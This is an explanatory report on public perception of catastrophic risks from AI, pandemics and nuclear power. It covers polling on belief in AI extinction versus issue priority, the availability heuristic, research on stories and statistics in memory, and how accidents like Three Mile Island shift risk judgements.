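# How stories and scenarios affect public awareness of catastrophic technology risks

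## What is the difference between knowing about a risk and having it in mind?

Nuclear weapons, engineered pathogens and artificial intelligence (AI) could, by accident or on purpose, kill far more people than any ordinary disaster. Psychologists, political scientists and campaigners have long tried to work out how the public becomes aware of such dangers, and how remembered disasters, films, crisis exercises and written scenarios affect that awareness. But awareness takes several forms. A person can know that a technology might cause a catastrophe, say so to a pollster, and then not think about it for months.

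A US poll illustrates the gap between knowing about a risk and having it in mind. For *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), the online magazine The Argument surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Of these voters, 27% said AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. The poll found that 25% of all respondents said extinction was likely and did not rank AI in their top two.

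People who thought AI would probably cause human extinction were hardly more likely than others to rank it as a top political issue. While 27% expected extinction, 25% expected it without ranking AI as a top issue, so about 93% of those who expected extinction did not make AI a priority. (The published figures are whole percentages, so the true share could be anywhere from about 89% to 96%.) Only about 2% both expected extinction and ranked AI highly, which leaves some 4% who ranked AI highly but did not call extinction likely. So roughly 7% of those who expected extinction made AI a priority, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else, and rounding alone could account for a difference that small.

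The numbers don't support the headline's "don't care," because someone who ranks the cost of living and healthcare first may still care a good deal about AI.

### The terms

Risk perception is how likely and how bad a person judges a danger to be, which may differ from its actual probability and harm. Salience is how readily the risk comes to mind without a prompt. Pollsters measure it by spontaneous mention, the share of people who name the risk in answer to an open question. Issue priority is whether a person ranks the risk among the few problems that matter most to them. Support for action is separate from these, because people can favour a law or a treaty when a pollster describes it and never think of it otherwise.

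The Argument's voters had a grim risk perception but gave AI a low issue priority. We can't infer salience from their answers, because a voter might often worry about AI and still rank the rent above it. Similarly, sharks come to mind readily at the beach, but few people think they are among the country's main problems. Writers on public opinion often use "salience" both for how readily an issue comes to mind and for how important the public thinks it is. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), a paper of advice to campaigners on AI risk, uses the word for an issue's rank among the problems the public thinks important. This report calls that rank issue priority, and uses "salience" only for how readily a risk comes to mind.

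A scenario is a description of a possible sequence of future events, with or without a stated probability, such as an account of how a misread radar signal leads to a nuclear exchange. Climate scientists use "storyline" more specifically to mean a self-consistent account of past or plausible future events to which they assign no prior probability. A storyline might describe how last summer's flood would have unfolded in a warmer world, with no estimate of how often such floods will happen. For AI, the risk discussed here is mostly existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently disempowers humanity.

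### Four ways of asking

The simplest way to find out whether people believe in a danger is to describe it and ask whether it could happen or how likely it is. When asked this way, many people say they believe in the danger. In early October 2026, 62% of US voters said that AI could get out of control and put the future of humankind at risk, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*.

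The share of people who say AI threatens humanity depends heavily on the answers a poll offers. When the research firm Public First polled 2,064 US adults for Politico in mid-September 2026, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% saw a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). Together, the three groups make up the 63% in Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*, while the first two make up 37%. Some of the difference between that 63% and The Argument's 27% may reflect a real rise in fear over the summer, but "moderate risk" and "likely" are different thresholds. Whatever the threshold, such an answer shows only that a person agrees with a statement when asked about it, and they may never have considered it before the interview.

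Asking how concerned people are looks like a way to find out how heavily the belief weighs on them. A survey from 2023 shows why concern and likelihood need separate treatment. That April, weeks after an open letter from technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in some AI development, YouGov polled 1,000 US adult citizens about nine possible causes of human extinction. It published both figures for six of them:

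| Possible cause of extinction | At least somewhat concerned | At least somewhat likely |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 66% | 70% |
| World war | 66% | 67% |
| AI | 46% | 44% |
| Act of God | 42% | 62% |
| Global inability to have children | 31% | 36% |
| Alien invasion | 25% | 25% |

AI ranked fifth of the nine risks by concern, behind pandemics (53%), climate change (52%) and the two kinds of war, but near the bottom by likelihood. An act of God ranked sixth by concern but third by likelihood, perhaps because many of the people who expect God to end the world do not dread it.

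The question "how concerned are you about the possibility that AI will end the human race?" can be read in two ways. One respondent takes it to be about the current danger, and discounts the badness of extinction by how improbable it seems. Another takes it to be about how bad the outcome would be, and can answer "very concerned" while thinking the chance is minute. A table of results doesn't show which reading a "very concerned" answer reflects. People also tend to answer the question they think the pollster has in mind, and some will say "very concerned" just to show that they consider the subject serious. Both habits probably raise reported concern somewhat.

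The answer options matter here too. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* reports that 52% of voters in early 2026 were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. The other choices were "not very" and "not at all", so mildly uneasy voters had no middle option. The YouGov poll let people answer "somewhat", as 28% did about AI.

In 2023, YouGov asked people how concerned they were about the end of the human race before naming any cause, and 43% were at least somewhat concerned. When it then asked about extinction by nuclear weapons, 66% were at least somewhat concerned, even though anyone worried about that is also worried about extinction. YouGov called this an example of the conjunction fallacy, in which people judge a detailed event more probable than a broader event that contains it. The label fits only loosely, because concern is not a probability.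 A simpler explanation is that naming a threat brings it to mind, and people worry more about what they are thinking about (they also judge events likelier when examples come easily, which psychologists call the availability heuristic). If so, every question that names AI as a cause of extinction partly creates the concern it measures.

Open-recall questions avoid this by not suggesting any answers. Each month Gallup, the US polling company, asks a sample of Americans, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) records that the July 2026 interviews were with 1,200 adults, by telephone, and that respondents could give more than one answer. The nearest category to AI in *Most Important Problem*, Gallup's running table of results, is "Advancement of computers/technology", which covers more than AI. Under 0.5% of respondents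 gave an answer in that category in May, June and July 2026, and 1% did in August and September. In a sample of that size, 1% is about a dozen people, so the rise is weak evidence of a change. In June, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked 2,000 registered voters to name the most important political issue in a few words of their own. AI was not among the dozen categories it reported, which went as low as 1%, for climate. Any mentions of AI must have been counted under "other", at 6%, or under a broader heading such as the economy.

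Near-zero results like these show that AI is rarely the first national problem Americans name. They are weaker evidence of how readily AI comes to mind, because the word "important" makes the question partly about priority. A person might think of AI first but answer "inflation". The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, has used a cleaner test in a series of surveys, asking people to name, without prompting, whatever they think could cause human extinction.

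The remaining method is ranking, in which people choose between issues. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) is typical: 1,012 likely voters picked the biggest issue facing the country from a list of 16 in random order, then the second biggest from the rest. The list reminds people of every issue on it, so their answers mostly reflect their priorities rather than what they happen to remember. But an issue can fall in the ranking because another has become more pressing, for example when petrol prices rise. An issue can also rank low while growing in importance. Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine* reported in spring 2026 that AI ranked 29th of 39 issues for voters but had risen in importance more than any other. A low-ranked issue can still affect votes. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that AI data centres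 were a major factor for over half of voters in the November 2026 midterm elections, though not the most crucial issue.

AI also ranks low outside the United States. Trippenbach and colleagues report that in a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries (the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland), the use of AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Yet in various polls, around 60% of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

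### Why believe it and rank it low?

Part of the explanation is surely that a top-two list has little room, and inflation takes one of the places. But it would be odd for someone who really expects extinction to leave it off the list, and there are at least four other explanations.

One possible reason people rank AI low among political issues is that they believe it could cause extinction but forget about that risk when they think about politics. A survey could test this by asking a random half of the sample the extinction question before they rank the issues and the other half afterward. If forgetting is the reason, the first half should rank AI higher. Re-interviewing everyone some weeks later would show how fast the effect fades. Forgetting is a poor explanation when AI is already on the list and people still pass over it.

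Trippenbach and colleagues propose avoidance as an alternative to forgetting. They draw on terror management theory, which holds that people confronted with their own mortality defend themselves by minimising or dismissing the reminder. On this view, people do think of the risk but push the thought away, so more reminders could make things worse, whereas they should help if people simply forget. The supporting evidence comes from research on other subjects, such as conversations about cancer care. People may plausibly treat AI risk the same way, but that is an inference.

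Lakshya Jain, The Argument's director of political data, and his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that AI ranks low among voters' concerns because its dangers stay theoretical for people who see no effect on their own lives. Jain compared this to the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the Supreme Court ruling that had protected abortion. Overturning it was unpopular beforehand, but polls did not reveal how badly it would hurt Republicans until it happened. This explanation mixes distance from experience with distance in time, and it would help to separate them. In 2023, 18% of Americans told YouGov that the end of the human race was at least somewhat likely within the next decade, and 51% within the next millennium. So a respondent who calls extinction by AI "likely", with no date attached, may be thinking of the year 2900 and could quite reasonably put healthcare first. Asking for likelihoods by date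 would test this. If people who expect extinction within ten years rank AI no higher than people who expect it in five hundred, distance in time does not explain the low ranking.

Or people may think that nothing can be done. Someone could expect the worst and think about it often, yet see no point in making it a political priority. Trippenbach and colleagues don't include this in their list of barriers. There is some evidence against it as a general explanation. In 2023, 57% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development even when YouGov gave no arguments for one, and in Politico's 2026 poll 48% favoured a pause while 31% wanted development to continue. But people can favour a pause and still doubt that it will happen or that it would work. A direct test would describe a workable safeguard to a random half of respondents. If futility is the obstacle, that half should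 give AI a higher priority than the other respondents do, but give the same estimate of the danger without the safeguard.

At worst, many of the answers may carry no conviction. People will answer survey questions about subjects they have never thought about, and their answers need not be connected to how they vote or what they do. YouGov got the same total twice, but that doesn't show that individual people's views were stable. It had asked 20,810 adults the concern question earlier in April 2023, after items that might have primed them against AI, and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. When it removed those items and changed the order, it got 46% again. The totals would still repeat if half the sample answered on a whim each time.

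Comparing question formats is more informative. In YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,128 US adult citizens chose up to three most likely causes of extinction from a list. Of these, 55% chose nuclear war, 16% AI and 2% an alien invasion. Two years earlier, when respondents rated each threat separately, 70% thought nuclear war was at least somewhat likely to cause extinction, 44% thought so of AI and 25% of an alien invasion. The lists and dates differ, and a person can consistently consider a threat somewhat likely and leave it out of their top three. Still, when people had to choose, the share naming aliens fell close to zero, the share naming nuclear war stayed fairly high, and AI fell in between. This is roughly what we would expect if some of the professed belief about AI is firm and much of it is weak.

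To find out how many people who call extinction likely really believe it, pollsters would have to interview the same people again. Those who call it likely in both May and September, give it a similar probability each time, and sign something or spend money because of it can fairly be counted as believers. The Argument's poll interviewed each person only once, so its 27% may include many believers or few.

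## How does a remembered or imagined case become a judgement of risk?

Someone who has never considered whether AI could end humanity can still answer a pollster within seconds. No statistics exist for an event that has never happened, so the answer often rests on examples the person can remember or picture. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, named this reliance on examples that come easily to mind the availability heuristic. A person might estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of divorces among friends. The method usually works because common events are generally easier to recall than rare ones, but it goes wrong when examples come to mind easily for some other reason.

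Tversky and Kahneman showed that people can judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, K by about two to one. But it is easier to think of words by their first letter, and 105 of the 152 people chose first place for most of the letters. The median guess was that first place was twice as common. In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

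People can use the heuristic without listing examples, because they can sense how hard listing them would be. In another of the studies, people had seven seconds to estimate how many words they could make in two minutes from a set of nine letters. Across 16 sets, the average estimate correlated at 0.96 with the number of words people actually produced.

The examples do not have to be memories. Tversky and Kahneman asked people how many different committees of a given size they could form from a group of ten, and people gave higher numbers for small committees than for large ones. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, since every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight, but committees of two are easier to make up in one's head. People thinking about an unprecedented catastrophe also have to construct examples rather than remember them.

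Applying findings about committees to nuclear war is a large step. Tversky and Kahneman's 1973 experiments all concerned frequencies, which have correct answers. They discussed one-off events at the end of the paper but did not test how people judge them.

### Judged causes of death

*Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) reports the best-known test on real dangers. College students and members of the League of Women Voters, a US civic organisation, judged how often 41 causes of death killed Americans. In one version, participants were given the annual death toll for one cause and estimated the tolls for the others. In another, they chose the more common of two causes.

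In a study by Lichtenstein and colleagues, people misjudged how common different causes of death were in two ways. They overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. And among causes that killed similar numbers of people, they consistently guessed too high for some and too low for others. *Availability*, an essay from Read the Sequences that summarises the study, reports that participants thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, when disease killed about 16 times as many. They also thought homicide was more common than suicide, when the reverse was true. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggested that people hear more about some causes of death, or find them easier to remember or imagine. Participants could not correct for these biases even when told to avoid them.

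The overestimation of rare causes of death is weak evidence for availability, the idea that people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind. Anyone who is unsure of the numbers and guesses towards the middle of the range will overestimate small ones and underestimate large ones, regardless of which examples come to mind. Differences in people's estimates for causes that are about equally deadly are better evidence. These differences are usually taken to mean that people overestimate dramatic deaths, such as those from tornadoes and murders, because newspapers report so many of them.

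Later tests have undermined that reading. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed the original data and data from replications. He found strong evidence in every dataset that the media over-report dramatic causes of death. But people reliably overestimated those causes only in the 1978 data, and the evidence across all the datasets was against this bias. Further analyses suggested that people judge how common a cause of death is mostly from deaths among people they know. This is still a kind of availability, but the examples come from people's own circles rather than the news.

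The result may not apply to unprecedented catastrophes. Most people know someone who has died of heart disease, and can weigh that against what they read about murders. They have no such experience of a nuclear war between great powers, so they have much less to weigh against news, films and their own imagination.

### Imagining an event

If ease of imagining affects judgements of probability, getting someone to imagine an event should make it seem more likely. The psychologist John Carroll tested this around the 1976 US presidential election, in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (1978). He asked some people to imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others to imagine Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined Carter winning thought a Carter victory was more likely than the other group did. Neither group had learned anything new about the candidates, so imagining the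 outcome probably caused the difference.

But imagining an outcome can also make it seem less likely, if the outcome is hard to picture. Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues (1985), in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, described an invented illness to students. Some read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as headaches and muscle aches, and others read about symptoms that were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who had only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones judged themselves more likely to catch the disease, and those who tried to imagine the hard ones judged themselves less likely to catch it.

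Headaches are more common than inflamed livers, so comparing only the two lists would have mixed up how common the symptoms were with how easy they were to imagine. But students who imagined the hard-to-picture symptoms gave lower estimates than students who only read the same list, so the difficulty of picturing them is the likelier cause. People seem to have taken this difficulty as a sign that the illness was improbable.

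Warning the public by asking them to "imagine that AI takes over" could therefore backfire if they can't picture how it would happen. That is an extrapolation from an invented illness, and both experiments measured beliefs straight after the imagining, so we can't tell from them how long either effect lasts.

### How memories of other things fill the gap

The students had never come across a case of the invented disease, yet some found it easier to imagine than others did. They must have drawn on other memories, such as those of their own headaches. In *Imagining the Future*, the economists Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of how people use such memories to imagine a risk they have little or no experience of.

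In the model, a person who is asked about an event either repeats a statistic picked up from experts or the news, or recalls an experience and uses it to imagine the event. "Experience" here includes what happened to friends and what the person learned from the media.

The first step is recall. Every experience e has a similarity to the event, S(e), which lies between 0 and 1 and rises with the number of features they share. (If the event covers many possible instances, S(e) is the average similarity to them.) A death from Covid is more similar to a death from pneumonia than to a murder. Recent experiences also count as more similar, because they happened in circumstances closer to the present. The chance of recalling an experience is its share of the total similarity of everything in memory:

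r(e) = S(e) / Σ S(u)

The sum runs over all the person's experiences u. These compete for recall, so adding one makes each of the others less likely to come to mind, an effect psychologists call interference.

The next step is simulation, which means using the recalled experience to imagine the event. This succeeds with probability σ(e), which is higher for more similar experiences. Someone who recalls a death from pneumonia can readily imagine a death from Covid, while someone who recalls a new job can't. Averaging over everything the person might recall gives the estimate based on experience:

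π̂(E) = Σ r(e) × σ(e)

So similarity matters twice, once for whether a memory comes to mind and again for how useful it is. Finally, if π is the statistic and θ is the probability that the person relies on experience instead, the average estimate is:

π̂ = (1 − θ) × π + θ × π̂(E)

Suppose someone is estimating the chance that an engineered virus will cause a deadly pandemic, and has only three memories that could come to mind.

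| Memory | Similarity, S | Chance of recall, r | Chance of successful simulation, σ | r × σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Covid pandemic | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| A bad winter of flu | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| A car crash | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

The estimate based on experience is 0.18 + 0.03 = 0.21. If experts put the chance at 1% and the person is as likely to rely on experience as on the experts (θ = 0.5), the overall estimate is about 11%.

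Suppose that this person watches a documentary about a laboratory leak, with a similarity of 0.8 and a σ of 0.48. The estimate based on experience rises to (0.21 + 0.8 × 0.48) / 1.8 = 0.33, and the overall estimate to 17%. Suppose instead that they have four more mishaps, each as dissimilar as the car crash. None of these helps them to imagine a pandemic, but each sometimes comes to mind in place of Covid. The estimate based on experience therefore falls to 0.21 / 1.4 = 0.15, and the overall estimate to 8%, even though they have learned nothing about viruses.

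A new experience raises the estimate only if σ(e) is greater than the current π̂(E), because the new estimate is a weighted average of the old one and σ(e). The effect of a memory therefore depends on what else the person remembers. Adding Covid to memories of the flu and the car crash raised the person's experience-based estimate from 0.075 to 0.21. But if they had seen the documentary before Covid, Covid would have lowered the estimate slightly, from 0.345 to 0.33.

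The model also gives a reason why people overestimate rare events. Memories of other things help people imagine an event, but also make it harder to recall real instances of it. A rare event has few real instances to recall, so the help with imagining has the larger effect. For common events, the interference with recall has the larger effect, and people underestimate them.

Bordalo and colleagues assume that the statistic π is accurate and available, but there is no agreed figure for the risk of an engineered pandemic or a loss of control over AI. Without one, people presumably rely even more on what they can recall and imagine.

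### Covid in 2020

Bordalo and colleagues designed the model to explain odd results from surveys they had already run. In May, July and late 2020, before vaccines were available, they asked 4,525 Americans how many of every 1,000 people infected with Covid would die. The median answer was 3.3% and the mean 8.6%, while scientists at the time estimated the death rate at about 0.68%. The answers also varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 1.2% to 11%.

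Experiences unrelated to Covid were also associated with these estimates. People who had been in hospital for some other reason in the past year gave an average of 11.8%, compared with 7.9% for everyone else. Unexpectedly, younger people gave much higher estimates than older people. Those aged 18 to 30 put their own risk of dying if infected at 8% on average, when it was about 0.01%. Those over 69 put theirs at 3.6%, when it was about 4.7%.

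According to the model, a recent stay in hospital makes it easier to imagine dying of Covid, while a long life gives people many other troubles to think of instead. To test this, the researchers asked about more kinds of hardship in the later surveys. Having had Covid was associated with the largest increase in the estimated death rate, 0.44 of a standard deviation. This is strange from a purely statistical view, since everyone who answered had survived. Past serious illnesses and injuries were also associated with higher estimates, while hardships such as poverty, military service and dangerous work were associated with lower ones. Estimates differed as much between people with none of these other hardships and people with four as they did between people in states with no Covid deaths and people in states with 17,000.

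There was also some sign of interference. Among people with no history of serious health problems, those in the worst-hit states gave estimates 0.08 standard deviations higher than those in the least affected states, though the difference was only marginally significant. Local conditions made no difference to the estimates of people who had had serious health problems.

This evidence is suggestive at best. People who have done dangerous jobs may differ from others in many ways, including their tolerance of risk. Bordalo and colleagues reply that risk tolerance would not explain why people's own hardships affect their estimates for others, or why illness and poverty have opposite effects. The categories are also a little awkward, since the index of "non-health" hardships includes the serious illness or death of a loved one. Without that item, the effect of the index is weaker (p = 0.06). Unless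 researchers know everything a person remembers, the model predicts only how the effects rank. Lower estimates among Covid survivors would also have fit the model, as long as people who had had other illnesses gave even lower ones. The measured factors explained only about 13% of the variation in people's answers.

Before asking about Covid, Bordalo and colleagues asked people how many Americans have red hair. The third of respondents with the highest guesses put Covid's death rate at 12.2% on average, while the third with the lowest put it at 7.0%. Fear can't explain the connection, since people aren't afraid of red hair. A general tendency to give large numbers doesn't fit the data well either, because people who gave high guesses about red hair generally reacted more strongly to their own experiences, including those that went with lower estimates of Covid's danger. The researchers conclude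 that such people rely more on what they can imagine, which is a higher θ in the model.

### Reminders and cyberattacks

In May 2023 Bordalo and colleagues tested the model directly in an online experiment with 3,000 people. They asked participants how likely they were to be significantly affected, within five years, by a cyberattack on critical infrastructure such as power lines or hospitals. Before the question, they randomly split participants into four equal groups. The first had to think about a time when someone had stolen their identity or data, the second about a time they had struggled with money, and the third about losing a loved one to illness. Those who had had the experience answered four short questions about it. The fourth group got no reminder.

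At the end, participants rated how similar each experience was to a cyberattack. The table gives the average ratings and the effects on the estimated risk, in standard deviations, among people who answered the arithmetic checks correctly.

| Experience | Similarity to a cyberattack (1 to 7) | Effect of the reminder | Effect of having had the experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity or data theft | 5.95 | +0.22 | +0.40 |
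| Financial struggle | 3.22 | +0.12 | +0.30 |
| Loss of a loved one | 1.95 | +0.10 | +0.03 |

Past experiences had a bigger effect if people generally saw them as more similar to a cyberattack. The effects of reminders follow the same order, but the differences between them are small given standard errors of about 0.07. Differences between individuals are stronger evidence that similarity matters. Reminding people of a bereavement raised the estimate by 0.22 of a standard deviation among those who saw it as relatively similar to a cyberattack, but had almost no effect among those who saw it as less similar.

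However, participants rated similarity after estimating the risk, so part of the connection may come from their risk estimates influencing their similarity ratings. Someone who has just decided that a cyberattack is likely may see resemblances to it more readily.

The effect of the reminders shows that people can have a relevant memory and fail to use it until something brings it to mind. Everyone who answered questions about identity theft had already experienced it, and the reminder told them nothing new about cyberattacks. If they had already been using that experience, the reminder should have made no difference. The researchers assigned the reminders at random, so the increase can't be due to differences between the people who got them.

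Reminding someone of one thing should also make them less likely to think of others, but the evidence for this interference was weaker. Over the whole sample, the effect was small and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.21). It was clearer among people who seemed to rely more on experience, whom the researchers identified by their high guesses about how many US cities get more than a foot of snow in a year.

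This makes it hard to predict how an accident or a warning will affect people's estimates of another danger. After a computer failure, someone who sees it as a small version of an AI catastrophe may find the catastrophe easier to imagine, while someone who sees no resemblance may just think about the failure instead.

### What remains after a day

All these experiments measured beliefs within minutes. In *Stories, Statistics, and Memory*, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann (2024) measured how much the effects of stories and statistics on beliefs faded over one day. The effect of statistics fell by 73%, and that of stories by 32%. They called this difference the story-statistic gap.

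An earlier version of the paper, Graeber, Roth and Zimmermann's *Stories, Statistics, and Memory* (2022), describes the main experiment in detail. Participants guessed the chance that a randomly chosen review of each of three imaginary products was positive. They knew that any share of positive reviews was equally likely, so a sensible starting guess was 50%. For one product they then got a statistic, such as that 4 of 13 randomly selected reviews were positive. For another they got a single review with a story attached, such as one in which a rude waiter served a customer called Justin stale fish and Justin decided never to come back. For the third they got no information. They guessed straight away and again the next day, and accurate guesses gave them a chance of winning $30. The final sample was 985 people.

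At first the statistics moved beliefs slightly more, by 20.6 percentage points on average, compared with 18.3 for the stories. A day later the effect of the statistics had fallen to 5.6 points and that of the stories to 12.3. People had received no new information in between, so the change must have come from forgetting. When the researchers asked people what they remembered about each product, 61% correctly recalled that they had read a story and whether it was positive or negative. Only 27% could do the same for a statistic, and 7% could give the numbers.

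Graeber and colleagues explain why people remember stories better than statistics by similarity and interference, as in the model of Bordalo and colleagues. People mix up sets of numbers because they look alike, but the story about Justin is distinctive and harder to confuse with others. Emotion seems to explain only a little of the gap. When the researchers gave the stories neutral content, 49% of people still remembered them correctly, far more than remembered the statistics.

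The researchers tested this in several ways. The gap between stories and statistics grew when participants had to consider six products instead of three or one, because there was more to mix up. The effects of stories faded faster when the stories resembled one another, and both stories and statistics lost more of their effect when the products themselves were more alike. Asking people who had received a statistic to imagine a typical review as well didn't make its initial effect any bigger, but the effect lasted longer because the made-up details gave them something distinctive to remember.

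In the 2022 version of their paper, Graeber and colleagues found mixed or weak evidence that people remember a story better when its content is closely related to the question that prompts them to recall it. In the published version, they report that this similarity does improve recall.

In a column republished by RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, the three economists advise using statistics when people are about to act and stories when they will act later. They also recommend adding an anecdote that fits the statistics. This second piece of advice seems more useful because it doesn't require choosing between being accurate and being remembered.

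The experiment did not measure salience, which is its main limitation for catastrophic risks. On the second day, the researchers named each product and asked about it, so participants did not have to think of it on their own. A story that still affects someone's answer to a question may never cross their mind otherwise. The one-day delay was also short, and people have stronger feelings about a possible catastrophe than about an imaginary restaurant. The story-statistic gap is good evidence that stories have a more lasting effect on beliefs than statistics do when something prompts people to recall them.

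### Stories that survive correction

A memorable story can do harm if it is false or doesn't apply. *Learning From False Stories* (Musolff, Roth and Zimmermann, 2026), a later study by two of the same economists and a colleague, tested whether people can set such a story aside. In the study, 1,500 people judged four imaginary companies. For each company, they saw one analyst's verdict, good or bad, either alone or with a paragraph of explanation, for instance about how capable the managers were. They then learned whether the verdict was about that company or a different one. A verdict about a different company was irrelevant, so participants should have returned to their starting estimate of 50%.

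After the correction, people who had been given a bare verdict nearly returned to the baseline, ending up 1.3 percentage points away on average. People who had been given a story were still 4.2 points away, in the direction of the story. In further experiments, the researchers showed the correction on the same screen as the question, or made people confirm that they had read it. The difference between stories and bare verdicts remained, so people had probably not just missed the correction. Some of the residual effect came from people who said that the story had not influenced them. Stories read by an animated analyst on video had a somewhat larger effect than written ones, but that difference could have been due to chance.

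Musolff and colleagues think that people imagine the company as they read, and that this shifts their view of it before they weigh the verdict as evidence. When people learn that the verdict doesn't apply, they can discard what they inferred from it, but not the impression they formed by imagining the company. Consistent with this, people reported more vivid mental images of the company after an irrelevant story than after an irrelevant verdict. When they described the company aloud, their tone of voice also followed the slant of the story more closely.

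With neutral stories, the remaining difference was only 0.9 points, which was not statistically significant. In the earlier experiment, by contrast, people remembered neutral stories fairly well. Distinctive details may be enough to make a story memorable, but it may need a positive or negative slant to keep affecting people who know it doesn't apply. The two experiments used different tasks, though, and nobody has tested both effects together.

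The effects are small, but the stories were short, bland and about companies that don't exist. In one version with 1,000 participants, people knew before they read anything that the information concerned a different company. The stories still moved their estimates by 3.5 points, while verdicts alone moved them by 0.5. Readers of an invented disaster account are in a similar position, because they know from the start that it did not happen.

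## Why do unexpected disasters change perceptions more than warnings do, and for how long?

A real disaster can quickly change minds that years of warnings failed to change, because people can't dismiss it as something that didn't happen, as they can with an imaginary catastrophe. Their reasons for changing their minds depend partly on who was surprised.

A disaster can surprise experts as well as the public. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each spring. Chemists had predicted a slow thinning of the ozone layer but not this seasonal loss, so they too had to learn from it.

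Experts may foresee a danger that the public never hears about. In 2008, engineers at the Tokyo Electric Power Company calculated that a tsunami of over 15 metres could strike its Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. The public did not know of the estimate when a wave of roughly that height flooded the plant in March 2011.

People can also know about a danger without thinking about it. A family may have received a flood map when they bought their house and never looked at it again. A flood then teaches them almost nothing new about the odds. If they behave differently afterward, it is mainly because the flood brought the risk to mind, much as a reminder of identity theft did in the cyberattack experiment by Bordalo and colleagues.

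The Covid pandemic was mostly a surprise of this last kind. The US government published a national strategy for pandemic influenza in 2005, and the British government put pandemic influenza among the gravest dangers in the risk register it began publishing in 2008. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. These documents were public, and most people had heard of the Black Death. But before the pandemic, few Americans named disease when Gallup asked them each month for the country's most important problem. In April 2020, 45% named the coronavirus, but by the middle of 2022 only a few per cent did.

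This comparison overstates the effect of surprise. By April 2020 the virus was killing thousands of Americans a week, so it was a more important problem than in 2019. The pandemic also gave experts some new information, since they had planned mainly for influenza and had not expected governments to close schools and workplaces for months.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and signal value

Some accidents change perceptions far more than others that kill many more people. The psychologist Paul Slovic gave the best-known explanation in *Perception of risk* (1987). He and his colleagues had asked people to rate dozens of hazards on characteristics such as how new the danger was, whether people could control their exposure, and whether it could kill many at once. Many of these ratings were correlated. For example, people usually rated the hazards they thought uncontrollable as potentially catastrophic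 too. The researchers used factor analysis, which statistically reduces many overlapping scales to a few underlying ones, and found two main dimensions.

One dimension, dread, covers hazards that people fear, can't control and think could cause a catastrophe, especially if some people bear the risk while others get the benefit. A hazard scores high on the other dimension, unfamiliarity, if it is new or invisible, if scientists understand it poorly, or if its harm takes years to appear. Handguns scored high mainly on dread, microwave ovens mainly on unfamiliarity, and nuclear power on both.

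The more people dreaded a hazard, the riskier they judged it and the more strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Experts' judgements followed expected deaths more closely. Students and members of the League of Women Voters both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of 30 activities and technologies, while experts ranked it twentieth. These results are group averages, so they explain why people fear nuclear power more than bicycles, but not why some people fear it more than others do.

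Slovic argued that people treat an accident as a source of information. Its signal value is what it seems to reveal about how well people understand and control the technology. A train crash can kill dozens of people and have little signal value, because people already know that trains sometimes crash. A small accident with an unfamiliar technology can have more, because it may suggest that nobody has the technology under control.

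The standard example is the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, 12 days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear reactor. A valve stuck open, the operators misread the situation and reduced the flow of cooling water, and about half of the core melted. *Nuclear Power Coverage Focused Morbidly on Risk* (Los Angeles Times, 1994) reports that nobody died and that an independent review found no convincing evidence of extra cancers nearby over the next six years. It adds that residents probably ran a greater risk by driving away than by staying.

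Yet Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988), in *The Social Amplification of Risk*, judged that few accidents in US history had had such serious consequences for society as Three Mile Island. They listed the damage to the plant's owner, stricter regulation, reduced operation of reactors around the world and greater public opposition to nuclear power. They thought the accident might also have made people more worried about chemical manufacturing and genetic engineering. But it can't have caused all of the nuclear industry's troubles. US utilities had already ordered very few reactors since the mid-1970s, as costs rose and demand for electricity grew more slowly than they had expected.

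A strong reaction to a harmless accident can be quite rational. Suppose people think there is a 90% chance that the industry is right about its reactors, and that one will melt down in every 20,000 years of operation. They give the other 10% to the possibility that reactors are much more dangerous, with one meltdown every 500 years. After the industry has run its reactors for a combined 500 years, one melts. The chance of this happening by then was about 2.5% if the industry was right, and about 63% if it was wrong. By Bayes' rule, the probability that reactors are dangerous becomes

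(0.1 × 0.63) / (0.1 × 0.63 + 0.9 × 0.025) ≈ 0.74

So it rises from 10% to 74%, whether or not the meltdown hurt anyone.

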